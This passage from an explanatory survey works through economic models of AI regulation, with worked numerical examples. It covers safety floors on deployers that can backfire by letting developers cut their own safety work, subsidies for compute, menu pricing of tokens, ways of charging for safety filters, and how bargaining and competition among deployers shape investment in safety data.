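| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.086 | 0.500 | 0.414 | 0 |

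A floor of 0.40 lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40 because it makes doing nothing more profitable for the developer. Without the floor, a developer that did nothing would end up with a product at 0.25 and earn 0.125, so it prefers to do its part and earn 0.1875. With the floor, if the developer does nothing, the deployer must bring the product up to 0.40 or leave the market, and it has no reason to go further. The developer then earns 0.20, which is more than it would earn by doing its part.

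Laufer and colleagues call this regulatory backfiring. In the example, it happens at any floor between 0.375 and the original safety level of 0.5. At a floor just below 0.5, the developer loses almost no revenue by stopping its safety work and saves the 0.0625 that work cost. The developer loses another 0.005 in revenue for each 0.01 the floor is below 0.5, so stopping no longer pays once the floor is down to 0.375. At a floor just above 0.375, the product loses nearly a quarter of its safety.

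A floor of 0.40 also raises the two firms' combined safety costs from 0.125 to 0.16, even though the product becomes less safe. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the work it does, so splitting the work costs less than having one firm do it all.

Anyone who inspected only the deployer would see an improvement, because its contribution rises from 0.25 to 0.40. In a Fast Company Middle East article, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds an application for clinical notes. A rule may make the company do more while the developer does less, so the product could end up no safer. For the hospital tool, an authority would have to test the finished summaries or inspect the developer too, because the deployer's safety budget alone would be misleading.

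### How far safety can fall

A floor at or above the original level of safety cannot backfire, because the product must meet it or stay off the market. The danger comes from floors slightly below that level. An authority might choose such a floor to avoid disrupting firms, or set one by mistake because it cannot measure current safety exactly. At a floor of exactly 0.5, the product stays as safe as before, but the deployer pays for all the safety work and earns nothing.

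The range of safety floors that backfire depends on how much of the safety work the developer would do without a floor. Laufer and colleagues find that the range is wider, and the loss of safety larger, when the developer receives more of the revenue. With both firms' costs as before, final safety without a floor is 0.5 however the revenue is split, but the developer does a fraction of the work equal to its revenue share.

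| Developer's revenue share | Floors that backfire | Largest fall in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 to 0.50 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.375 to 0.50 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.30 to 0.50 | 39% |

A deployer with high costs has a similar effect. If the firms split the revenue equally but the deployer's work costs four times as much as the developer's, the developer does four fifths of the work without a floor. A floor moves some of that work to the deployer, which has higher costs, and can again reduce safety by up to 39 per cent. This case may be more realistic for safety work that requires retraining the model.

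A floor can still backfire if the firms respond by agreeing on a different revenue share. Laufer and colleagues work through an example with a floor of 0.49, in which two firms learn of the floor and then choose the share that maximizes their combined profit. The firms give the developer 87.75 per cent of the revenue. Each firm then does 0.245 units of safety work, so the product's safety level is 0.49, compared with 0.50 without a floor. Their combined profit falls slightly, from 0.375 to 0.370, and the developer gets all of it because the deployer's revenue only just covers its costs.

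A deployer that earned 0.1875 before the floor might refuse to work for nothing, as many participants did in the laboratory experiments on supplier contracts. But refusal would do little to prevent backfiring here. Suppose revenue is split equally and the deployer leaves the market unless it earns at least 0.10. The developer then has to do some safety work to keep the deployer, which protects the deployer's income, but floors between about 0.39 and 0.50 still backfire, compared with 0.375 to 0.50 when the deployer accepts any profit at all.

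### Floors as a commitment device

The two firms would earn the most together if each added 0.5, for a final safety level of 1.0. Each would then earn 0.25, compared with 0.1875 without an agreement. They might agree to this before either invests, but once the developer has added its 0.5, the deployer can earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it would earn without an agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it does not add 0.5.

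Floors can make the agreement credible. For example, the authority could require the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 before releasing the model, and the finished product to reach 1.0.

| Floor on the developer | Floor on the product | Final safety | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
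| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.086 | 0.500 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | none | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With both floors, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more, so each would be willing to pay up to 0.0625 for the rule. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of regulation a commitment device because it stops either firm from breaking a promise that both would like to keep.

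A floor of 1.0 on the product alone achieves the same safety but divides the costs very differently. The developer does only enough to keep the deployer in the market, and the deployer pays 85 per cent of the total cost. With a floor on the developer alone, the deployer benefits from a safer model without doing more itself, and the developer's profit falls. The developer would leave the market if that floor were above about 0.68, so such a floor could not raise final safety above about 0.93.

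A floor on the developer can also prevent product floors from backfiring. If the developer must reach 0.1, only product floors between 0.395 and 0.5 backfire. If it must reach 0.2, only those between 0.455 and 0.5 do. A developer floor of 0.25, the level the developer would choose without regulation, eliminates the range completely. It would require no extra safety work from the developer, but would prevent it from stopping that work once the deployer has to meet a floor.

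Laufer and colleagues suggest that gains of this kind may help explain why some AI firms have openly called for regulation. Developers may also support regulation because they gain at the deployer's expense. In the example, the developer earns 0.25 under the two floors that are best for both firms together, but 0.414 when only the product has a floor of 1.0. It would earn the most, 0.422, with a product floor of 1.125, which would leave the deployer with nothing. A developer's support for strict rules on how deployers use its models is therefore weak evidence that those rules share the costs fairly.

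The firms could also try to write these floors into a private contract. Laufer and colleagues point out that their regulation works like a more complex contract than a plain revenue share, which their results show to be inferior. But a court would need to measure safety to enforce such a contract. An authority would also need to measure safety to enforce its floor, although it might have inspection powers that a business partner lacks.

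### What the theorems require

The results do not depend on the numbers used above. Laufer and colleagues prove two theorems for the version in which customers pay only for safety, provided that each firm's cost rises with the square of its work and each firm receives some of the revenue. There is always a floor on the product, below the original level of safety, that backfires. There is also always a pair of floors, slightly above the firms' original choices, that makes the product safer and both firms richer.

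A small change to the earlier example shows why the second theorem holds. Suppose the floors raise the developer's level from 0.25 to 0.26 and the product's from 0.50 to 0.52. Each firm does an extra 0.01 of safety work at a cost of about 0.005, but the product improves by 0.02, so each receives another 0.01 in revenue. Without the floors, a firm that did the extra work alone would receive only another 0.005 and make no gain.

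The journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026), concentrates on a game in which customers pay for performance as well as safety. In the basic case, work on performance and work on safety do not affect each other's cost, and customers value a unit of each equally. With an equal revenue split, the floors that backfire are still those between 0.375 and 0.5.

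The deployer does better in this version of the model because it also earns money from performance. At a product floor of 0.49, its profit falls from 0.375 to 0.192 instead of almost to zero. But this also lets the developer leave safety to the deployer at higher floors. The developer now does no safety work until the floor exceeds 0.75, whereas it had to resume some above 0.5 when customers paid only for safety. The first version of the paper reports simulations in which the developer likewise works only on performance and the deployer brings the product up to the safety floor.

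Performance work can also make safety work more expensive or cheaper. Suppose a firm that adds a units of performance and b units of safety pays

pa² + 2kab + qb².

Work on performance or safety makes the other more expensive if k is positive and cheaper if k is negative. For example, k may be positive because a model that can answer more kinds of medical question needs tests on more kinds of patient. If customers pay u for each unit of performance and w for each unit of safety, the theorem on backfiring requires k to be less than the smallest of √(pq), pw/u and qu/w for both firms. This condition ensures that the firms do some work on both performance and safety without regulation.

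The condition also shows when a floor is less likely to backfire. Suppose p, q and w are all 1, k is 0.5 and the firms split the revenue equally.

| What customers pay per unit of performance | Safety without a floor | Floors that backfire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.125 to 0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | none |

When performance and safety make each other more expensive, the range narrows as customers value performance more, because firms neglect safety and there is less of it to lose. If neither affects the other's cost, the range stays the same, and if they make each other cheaper, it widens.

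Firms do no safety work on their own when customers do not pay for safety and safety work does not make performance work cheaper. A floor cannot reduce safety in that case. If the hospital using the tool can tell safe summaries from dangerous ones and pays more for the safe ones, the market already supplies some safety, which a badly chosen floor could reduce. If the hospital cannot tell the difference, or does not expect to pay for injuries to patients, the market may supply almost none. Even a low floor on the deployer would then make patients safer, although the deployer might bear most of the cost.

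The theorem on mutual gains needs the stricter condition that the absolute value of k is below the same limit. When performance and safety strongly support each other, the market may already give the firms enough reason to invest in both, so requiring more safety work may not raise their profits. Floors could still make the product safer, but the firms might no longer have a reason to want them.

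All these theorems assume that costs rise with the square of the work. Laufer and colleagues expect the first proof to work almost unchanged if costs rise with a higher power, but they do not work through that case. The theorems show that both harmful and beneficial floors exist, but not how common either kind is.

Laufer and colleagues therefore solved the basic game for a grid of floors and revenue shares, letting the firms bargain in each of the three ways mentioned earlier. Under each method, only a narrow set of floors backfired, with modest effects on safety. Floors that benefited both firms were more common, and combined profit was highest with a developer floor of 0.5 and a product floor of 1.0. In this example, an authority that chose floors for both firms at random would be more likely to help them than to reduce safety.

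### One floor for three unlike deployers

A general-purpose model may serve hospitals, law firms and banks, and the same safety floor can affect their suppliers differently. The papers illustrate this with one developer and three deployers, one in each field. In the first version, from March 2025, a common floor of 1.2 on the deployers backfires for two of them and reduces the three products' combined safety. In the June 2025 revision and the 2026 journal article, the floor backfires for all three.

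The height of the floor can affect how many products become less safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of the three deployers splits its revenue equally with the developer, and customers pay 1 for each unit of safety. Adding x units of safety costs the low-cost deployer 0.5x², the medium-cost one x² and the high-cost one 2x². The developer makes one model for all three, and bringing it to safety level d costs 3d².

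| Rule | Shared model | Low-cost deployer's product | Medium-cost deployer's product | High-cost deployer's product | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no floor | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| product floor of 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.638 |
| product floor of 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.718 |
| product floor of 0.45 and developer floor of 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.663 |

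At a floor of 0.36, all three products become less safe. The rule requires only the high-cost deployer to do more safety work, but this lets the developer do less safety work on the model all three products share. The low-cost deployer's product was twice as safe as the rule required, but its customers are also less protected than before.

At a floor of 0.45, the high-cost deployer's product becomes safer, the other two become less safe, and total safety falls from 1.63 to 1.51. The floor may still prevent more harm than it causes if the high-cost deployer makes the hospital tool and the other two products summarise contracts and bank statements.

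Adding a developer floor of 0.25 removes the conflict. The low-cost and medium-cost deployers' products return to their original safety levels, and the high-cost deployer's product stays at 0.45. Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in their illustration, where floors on both layers improve the least safe product without making the others less safe. The developer also earns more than with no floor, because it still receives half the revenue from the high-cost deployer's extra safety work.

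An authority could instead set a separate floor for each field. If each floor matched the product's current level of safety, none of the three products could become less safe. But the developer would cut its own level to 0.07, and the deployers would have to make up the difference and bear almost all of the cost of safety.

### From the model to a law

Real rules rarely consist of a single number. Laufer and colleagues cite Colorado's AI Act, the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047, which did not become law, as rules that distinguish developers from deployers. They do not model any of them in detail or measure their effects on firms. The EU's Act places duties on both developers and deployers, so it does not closely resemble a floor on deployers alone.

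The journal article is more cautious about this than the first version. In it, Laufer and colleagues describe their findings as possibilities within a model, not observations of current policy or recommendations. They also say that the model is too abstract to help a government choose between taxes and product liability. To find backfiring in practice, a researcher would need to compare developers' safety work and the product's safety before and after a rule on deployers took effect. A fall in developers' work would support the model's account of why floors backfire, but the floor would have backfired only if the product also became less safe.

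The model treats safety as one quantity that either firm can supply, so a deployer can easily replace the developer's missing work, at a cost. For the hospital tool, even extensive checking by the deployer may not fully replace training that makes the AI model less likely to invent a diagnosis. If so, a developer that stopped such training might lose its deployers' business because they could not meet the floor. A rule that doesn't name the developer could then still keep it working on safety, provided the authority tested for failures that only the developer can fix.

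In the game, the deployer can also only add to safety, but in practice fine-tuning can weaken an AI model's safeguards. In their June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues cite 2023 work that found this could happen even when users did not intend it, and they note that the problem is especially relevant when anyone can download and alter the model. If fine-tuning weakened the safeguards, a floor on the developer alone would be less effective, because some of the required safety might be lost before the tool received a patient's notes. This strengthens the argument for testing the finished product as well.

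### Competing deployers and open models

If several deployers worked in the same field, the developer's decision to do less would affect rivals who may differ in how easily they can make up for it. Laufer and colleagues leave open how competition would change their results, but note that the answer would depend on whether the developer charges every field the same revenue share, the same fixed price or a different price. Competition between developers could also change the results, since some might specialise in safer models for the fields that value them most. Safety floors may not backfire under all these conditions.

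Another extension concerns rules on openness, which might require a developer to share its model or information about how it works. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the fine-tuning game to deployers that compete and enter the market over time. According to Laufer and colleagues, the paper found that openness can backfire too.

In the basic game, an openness rule could reduce safety by cutting the developer's share of revenue, although the game is much simpler than a market with entry and competition. If the deployer's safety work costs four times as much as the developer's and the two firms split revenue equally, final safety is 0.31. If an openness rule then lets the deployer use the model more cheaply and cuts the developer's share to 25 per cent, the developer does half as much safety work. The deployer does more because it keeps more of the revenue,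 but final safety still falls to 0.22.

Openness might also lower the deployer's safety costs, because the deployer could inspect the model directly instead of guessing at its weaknesses. If the rule halved those costs, final safety would return to 0.31, and a larger saving would make the product safer than before. The effect of an openness rule on safety would therefore depend on how much it helps deployers with their own safety work and how much revenue it costs the developer.

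## Compute subsidies and the developer's own prices, 2025 to 2026

In the fine-tuning game, the two firms split the product's revenue, and the developer sets no price. Many developers instead publish prices and let deployers decide how much to buy. A subsidy that lowers the developer's costs then affects deployers and their customers only through the prices the developer chooses. Qian, Mehra and Liu model this effect in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (December 2025). They model the quality of AI products, not their safety, so their results apply to safety only if customers notice it and pay for it as they do for quality.

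### Two prices and two deployers

The model has one developer and two competing deployers, such as two firms that sell note-summarising tools to the same hospitals. The developer charges F for each unit of data that a deployer uses in fine-tuning. It also charges I for each query in inference, which means running the finished model to answer customers. Each unit of data raises the product's quality by one unit, and each sale takes one query. If a deployer uses V units of data and makes d sales at a price of p, then

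deployer's profit = (p − I)d − FV − gV²

developer's profit from that deployer = Id + FV − hV².

The cost of preparing the data depends on g, and the cost of computing depends on h. Preparation can be expensive. For example, Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours on 30,000 legal questions for its legal assistant.

Demand for each product is

d = m − p − a(p − p′) + V + b(V − V′),

where p′ and V′ are the rival's price and data. A higher a means that customers switch more readily to a cheaper product, and a higher b means that they switch more readily to a better one.

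The developer announces both of its prices first. The deployers then choose how much data to use, see each other's quality and set their own prices.

We can again solve the game backward from the last stage. Each deployer raises its price until the extra margin no longer makes up for the lost sales. If a is 1 and both deployers use the same amount of data, that price is (m + V + 2I)/3, so they pass on two thirds of any rise in the inference price. One stage earlier, each deployer adds data until the extra profit from a better product just covers the fine-tuning price and the cost of preparing the data. The developer foresees both choices. A lower fine-tuning price earns it less per unit of data but leads to better products and therefore more queries.

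With a and b at 1 and m at 100, the solution is

V = 43,500/(1,350C − 841) and d = 45,000C/(1,350C − 841), where C = h + 2g.

Preparation counts twice in C because each extra unit of data costs the deployer more to prepare than the last, so the developer has to lower its price on every unit to sell one more.

### How a subsidy passes through

Several Chinese cities subsidise computing for AI. According to Qian and colleagues, Beijing offers 100 million yuan a year and covers up to 30 per cent of a firm's computing costs, while Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan and covers up to 50 per cent. In the model, the authority pays a fraction of the developer's computing costs for fine-tuning. The table applies a 50 per cent subsidy to three invented sets of costs.

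| Preparation cost g, compute cost h | Data per deployer | Fine-tuning price | Inference price | Each deployer's profit | Customers' gain | Cost of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 41.5 → 47.6 | 6.3 → 2.6 | 51.4 → 51.6 | 511 → 564 | 490 | 453 |
| 1 and 1 | 13.6 → 17.2 | 12.2 → 7.1 | 50.5 → 50.6 | 536 → 569 | 201 | 295 |
| 1 and 5 | 5.1 → 8.3 | 24.0 → 19.5 | 50.2 → 50.3 | 522 → 517 | 158 | 345 |

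In every row the developer lowers its fine-tuning price, and the deployers respond by using more data. In the middle row, each deployer's fine-tuning bill falls from 165 to 122. But its preparation bill rises from 184 to 295, and its inference bill rises from 2,122 to 2,245 because a better product attracts more queries. Its sales revenue rises by 223, so it ends up slightly better off.

In the last row, computing is so expensive that deployers use little data to begin with, so a lower price per unit saves them little. They respond to it by using 64 per cent more data, and their fine-tuning bills rise despite the lower price. Each would prefer to spend less, but would be worse off if it fell behind the other. Qian and colleagues find that a subsidy reduces deployers' profits only when the compute cost is above a threshold, while the developer always gains.

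The inference price barely changes in these examples. Qian and colleagues expect the developer to raise it as demand grows, but their formulas also allow it to fall. When a is 1, the price falls after a subsidy if b is above about 1.17, because the developer then earns more by encouraging deployers to compete on quality.

In all three rows, the subsidy increases consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to customers and what they pay for it. Qian and colleagues call a subsidy cost-effective only if this gain exceeds the public money spent, which happens only when C is low enough. With a and b at 1, C must be below about 1.87, so only the first row qualifies. In that row, the gain exceeds the cost by 37 at a subsidy rate of 50 per cent, close to the best possible, but by only 17 at 75 per cent.

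This test leaves out profits. In the middle row, the developer gains 233 and the two deployers together gain 65. Adding the customers' gain of 201 brings the total to 499, well above the 295 that the authority spends. A government could therefore defend the subsidy if it wanted to help domestic AI firms, but not if it cared only about hospitals and their patients.

### Sharper competition

An authority can also try to change how deployers compete. Rules that make prices easier to compare should increase price competition. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, made Ticketmaster show full ticket prices upfront. Rules against false claims should increase competition on quality. The Commission acted against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and falsely claimed that it could replace human legal expertise.

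The next table raises either a or b from 1 to 1.25, with no subsidy.

| Costs g and h | What becomes sharper | Data per deployer | Product price | Consumer surplus | Developer's profit | Each deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | nothing | 13.6 | 71.5 | 1,770 | 4,207 | 536 |
| 1 and 1 | price competition | 13.1 | 70.2 | 1,840 | 4,290 | 524 |
| 1 and 1 | quality competition | 14.7 | 71.4 | 1,873 | 4,327 | 496 |
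| 0.6 and 0.2 | nothing | 41.5 | 81.4 | 3,607 | 6,006 | 511 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | price competition | 38.6 | 79.5 | 3,486 | 5,905 | 553 |

Sharper price competition reduces what a deployer can earn from a better product, so it uses less data. When data is cheap, customers lose more from the drop in quality than they gain from the lower price, but when data is expensive, deployers use little of it anyway and the lower price matters more. In this example, sharper competition starts to help customers rather than harm them once C is above about 1.82. Price competition therefore tends to help customers where a subsidy isn't worth its cost, and to harm them where it is. As computing becomes cheaper, the case for subsidies improves and the case for sharpening price competition weakens.

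In the last row, deployers also earn more under tougher price competition. They had been spending heavily to match each other's quality, and both cut back because the return on quality is lower.

In the model, sharper quality competition always benefits customers and lowers deployers' profits. The developer gains because it sells more of both services. Its total profit is proportional to sales, and consumer surplus is proportional to the square of sales, so the two always rise and fall together. In the model of safety floors, a developer's support for a rule was weak evidence that the rule shared costs fairly. Here its support would be good evidence that customers benefit, but not that the benefit is worth the public money or that deployers share in it.

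### When customers cannot see safety

These results depend on V appearing in the demand formula. If V measured safety work, such as fine-tuning the hospital tool on notes with easily missed allergies, the results would carry over only if hospitals noticed the improvement and paid for it. In the model, demand responds to every unit of quality, although Qian and colleagues point out that customers find it hard to judge AI products, for example because they cannot easily predict how often a model will make things up.

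Suppose hospitals notice only half of each safety improvement. A deployer then needs two units of data to produce one visible unit, and because costs rise with the square of the data, that unit costs four times as much. With g at 0.6 and h at 0.2, each deployer uses 12.9 units of safety data instead of 41.5. The 50 per cent subsidy raises this to 14.1, an increase of 1.1 units when calculated from the unrounded totals. The increase was 6.1 units when safety was fully visible.

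If hospitals cannot tell which product is safer, deployers do no safety work, so a subsidy that covers half the cost of that work has no effect. Stronger competition on quality does not help either, because hospitals do not know which product to switch to.

A subsidy could even make products less safe. Deployers would still use cheaper fine-tuning to improve what customers do notice, such as fluent summaries or support for more document types, and this fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. An authority could restrict the subsidy to safety data, but it would then have to distinguish safety work from other work, as it would under a cost share.

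In the example, making safety fully visible would raise safety data from 12.9 to 41.5 units without any subsidy. Reliable public tests of finished tools might therefore improve safety much more than cheap computing, although someone would have to pay for them. Tests would help less where the hospital does not expect to pay for patients' injuries, but liability could still give the deployer a reason to do safety work.

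### A menu for unlike deployers

The two deployers in this model are identical, so one pair of prices suits both. A real developer sells to customers as different as a national hospital supplier and a two-person firm with a few clinics, and usually cannot tell in advance how much each would pay. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) shows how a developer can offer a menu of plans and let buyers sort themselves by choosing one. Each plan has a fixed fee and a price per token, the small unit of text by which developers bill.

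A buyer may have many low-value tasks or a few high-value ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the developer can combine the number of tasks and their value into a single index. In one example, the index runs from 0 to 1 and equals the value of each task times the square root of the number of tasks. Each token costs the developer 0.125.

| Buyer's index | Fixed fee | Price per token | Tokens bought | Total bill | Average per token |
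|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | no suitable plan | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.125 | 47 | 6.58 | 0.14 |

The buyer at 1/2 does not want the top plan because, even at 0.125 per token, it would gain only 0.25 before paying the fee of 0.708. The buyer at 1 could avoid that fee by taking the small plan, but it would then pay twice as much per token, buy far fewer tokens and keep a surplus of 0.42 instead of 1.42. Each buyer therefore picks the plan meant for it, and the developer doesn't need to know which buyer is which.

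This works only if the small plan is unattractive to large buyers. At a price equal to cost, the buyer at 1/2 would use 2 tokens, but on its plan it uses 0.5. If the developer lowered the price of the small plan, large buyers would start switching to it, and the developer would lose their fees. A uniform cost share for different deployers had a similar defect.

The high price per token is a problem for safety. A deployer can catch an allergy missing from a summary by running the model again to compare the summary with the full notes. A small deployer on the middle plans pays up to twice the developer's cost per token for that check, while the largest deployer pays only the cost. Small deployers would therefore check less than the largest one, even if their patients are at equal risk. The developer could sell tokens for checking at cost, but it would need some way to stop deployers from using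 them to write summaries.

In the March 2026 revision of *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, the buyer commits to a total payment and receives a budget to spend on tokens at cost. Under this contract, the buyer at 1/2 in the example above would pay 0.21 for a budget of 0.06, and the buyer at 1 would pay 6.58 for a budget of 5.88. Checking is no longer expensive per token, but each check uses budget that the deployer could have spent on summaries. The paper compares its results with the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. The resemblance shows that such contracts exist, but not that developers chose them for the reasons in the model.

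Unlike some other work, *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) presents a model in which the best price per task does not depend on how much a customer buys. Buyers in the model differ in how much they use, how much they would pay and how long they are willing to wait, and they sort themselves between faster and slower hardware. The result supports charging every customer the same price per token for the same speed, so a small deployer would pay no more for a safety check than a large one.

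With a single developer, buyers with an index below 1/3 go without AI, but in practice they may turn to an open model that anyone can run. A slide version of *The Economics of Large Language Models* adds such models, sold at cost. For some parameter values, the buyers with the lowest index use only open models, while the leading developer sells to the rest. If the developer's filters run only on its own service, its pricing also determines which deployers operate without those filters.

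### Paying for safety filters

Suppose a developer adds a filter that checks every request and answer, at a cost of 1 per million tokens, and wants its customers to pay for it. It could add a surcharge to each token or charge every customer the same flat fee. A heavy user buys 5 × (24 − price) million tokens a month, where the price is per million tokens, and a light user buys a tenth as much. At a price of 4, the heavy user buys 100 million tokens and earns 1,000 after paying for them, while the light user buys 10 million and earns 100.

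| Charge for the filter | Heavy user's tokens | Heavy user pays | Heavy user loses | Light user's tokens | Light user pays | Light user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million tokens | 95 | 95 | 97.50 | 9.5 | 9.50 | 9.75 |
| flat fee of 55 each | 100 | 55 | 55 | 10 | 55 | 55 |

The surcharge costs both users just under 10 per cent of their earnings. This is slightly more than they pay in surcharge, because they also give up some tokens that were worth buying. The flat fee costs the heavy user 5.5 per cent of its earnings and the light user 55 per cent. A user half the size of the light one, earning 50, would leave the market rather than pay the flat fee of 55, although the surcharge would cost it about 5.

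If the filter is optional, the form of the charge also affects who uses it. Suppose the filter saves each user 2 per million tokens in accident costs, or 200 for the heavy user and 20 for the light one at their original volumes. Both would keep it at a surcharge of 1 per million tokens, but only the heavy user would keep it at a flat fee of 55. A flat fee therefore leads the smallest deployers to drop the filter first, even though each of their summaries is as risky as anyone else's.

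A flat fee is easier to justify when the filter's cost does not depend on use, as with designing it and testing it against new attacks. If such a filter costs 110 a month, the developer needs a surcharge of about 1.06 to cover it. The heavy user would then pay 100 but lose 102.8 overall, because the surcharge discourages some use that would have cost nothing extra to filter. If the developer instead offers a choice between the surcharge and a flat fee of 101, the heavy user takes the flat fee and loses less, the developer collects 1 more, and the light user keeps the surcharge.

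A surcharge can also make answers worse. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) describes a Stackelberg game in which a developer sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. The user can keep the default, choose another amount or leave. More reasoning improves accuracy, with diminishing returns. A small price rise costs a user who chooses its own amount a sum proportional to the tokens it buys, as in the table, and also leads it to buy less reasoning. The paper's formulas imply that if a surcharge raises the full cost of a reasoning token, including the delay, by 10 per cent, the errors that more reasoning could still have removed also rise by 10 per cent. A per-token surcharge for a filter that blocks some dangerous answers could therefore lead a deployer to accept more mistakes of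 other kinds. Charging for the filter per request would avoid this.

Users may also dislike a charge for reasons unrelated to its size. In the 2025 model in *User Psychological Perception and Pricing Mechanism of AI Large Language Model*, frequent small payments feel like repeated losses and make users less willing to pay. The model's two competing developers both choose subscriptions only when usage is frequent and users feel these losses strongly. But in the supplier experiments, retailers often rejected offers with a separate fixed fee. Nobody has yet shown whether firms paying for a safety filter would dislike frequent small payments or a fixed fee more.

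There is some evidence on how users respond to token prices in general. Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, fitted a model to traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' LLMs. In their model, developers set prices, and users divide their requests according to price, delay, congestion and how much they value each LLM. The fitted model accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in traffic. They inferred the value of each LLM from users' choices, so their estimates could reflect safety that users notice, but not failures that users never see.

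## Competing deployers and subsidies for safety work, 2026

In the models of subsidies and prices above, a deployer works on safety only if customers notice the difference. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), deployers have another motive because accidents cost them money through lost reputation or penalties. The model has one developer and several competing deployers. Each deployer decides how safe it wants its product to be, then does whatever work the developer has left undone. As long as deployers do some of the work, extra work by the developer changes who pays but doesn't make the final product safer.

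### How much safety a deployer wants

The developer moves first, choosing how much safety data to use in training its model. Each deployer then negotiates a fee for access, adds its own safety data, and finally decides how much to sell. For the hospital tool, a unit of safety data might be a set of patients' notes with correct summaries.

More data prevents more accidents, but with diminishing returns. If N is the total safety data behind a product, each unit sold costs the deployer

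c = a + b/N^β.

Here, *a* covers ordinary production costs and the cost of accidents that no amount of data would prevent, while b/N^β is the cost of avoidable accidents. If β is 1, doubling the data halves that cost. Tsoy takes the shape of the curve from research on how AI models improve with more data. Gordon and Loeb used the same form in 2002 to describe the risk of security breaches.

The developer's data helps every deployer but is less relevant to each product than the deployer's own. If the developer uses n units, they are worth n^ρ units of a deployer's own data, where ρ is the data's transferability and lies between 0 and 1. When ρ is 0.5, for example, 25 units of general medical data do as much for the hospital tool as 5 units of the hospitals' own notes. A deployer that adds k units therefore has the equivalent of N = k + n^ρ units of its own data. The model's safety before any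 extra work counts as the first unit, so n is at least 1.

A deployer keeps adding data until the last unit saves only as much as it costs. Let λ be the price of a unit of data, and A the profit a deployer loses when its cost per sale rises by 1. The deployer then stops at

N = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The developer's level n does not appear in this formula, so the deployer has a fixed target. If Ab is 64 and both β and λ are 1, the target is 8. A deployer that gets the equivalent of 2.5 units from the developer adds 5.5, and one that gets 5 adds 3. A deployer that gets more than 8 adds nothing.

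### Who pays for reaching the target

The fee divides the gain from each deal. The developer and the deployer settle on the fee that maximizes

(deployer's gain)^(1−φ) × (developer's gain)^φ,

where φ is the developer's bargaining power. Each pair takes the other deployers' fees as given, an approach that economists call Nash-in-Nash bargaining. If the fee is a subscription, a fixed sum on top of the cost of running the model, the developer receives a fraction φ of the gain. With φ at 0.5, a better model that saves a deployer 1 unit of data raises its fee by half a unit.

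Suppose there are ten deployers, φ and ρ are both 0.5, and a unit of data costs everyone 1. The developer's n units save each deployer n^0.5 units, and the developer recovers half of those savings through fees. It therefore chooses n = 6.25, which maximizes 10 × 0.5 × n^0.5 − n. The industry as a whole keeps all the savings, so if the deployers' target stayed the same, it would do best at n = 25, which maximizes 10 × n^0.5 − n.

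| Developer's level | Worth to each deployer | Each deployer adds | Final safety | Total data cost | Developer bears, after fees | Deployers bear, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra work) | 1 | 7 | 8 | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| 6.25 (developer's choice) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8 | 60.25 | 32.75 | 27.5 |
| 25 (best for the industry) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 54 | 39 | 15 |

Final safety is 8 in every row. The developer's choice of 6.25 saves the industry 9.75 compared with no extra work, while a level of 25 would save 16. The last two columns show why the developer stops at 6.25. It bears all of its own costs but only half of the deployers' data costs, which reach it through the lower fees that deployers with higher costs agree to. Moving from 6.25 to 25 would cost the developer 18.75 and bring in only 12.5 more in fees.

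Together, the deployers would gain 12.5 from that move, enough to cover the developer's loss of 6.25. But each deployer would gain only 1.25, too little to cover that loss alone, and each would rather leave the payment to the others. The fee negotiations cannot solve this problem because they begin after the developer has paid for its data.

A developer with more bargaining power (φ) invests more. It chooses 16 units when φ is 0.8 and the industry optimum of 25 when φ is 1, but at that point its fees equal everything the deployers save.

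### What competition does to safety

Competition affects both the deployers' target and the developer's work. Tsoy measures the similarity of the deployers' products from 0 (customers see them as unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). In the next table, similarity is 0.5 and the number of deployers varies while the market size stays fixed. The other numbers are as before.

| Deployers | Each deployer's target | Worth of developer's work | Each deployer adds | Final safety |
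|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
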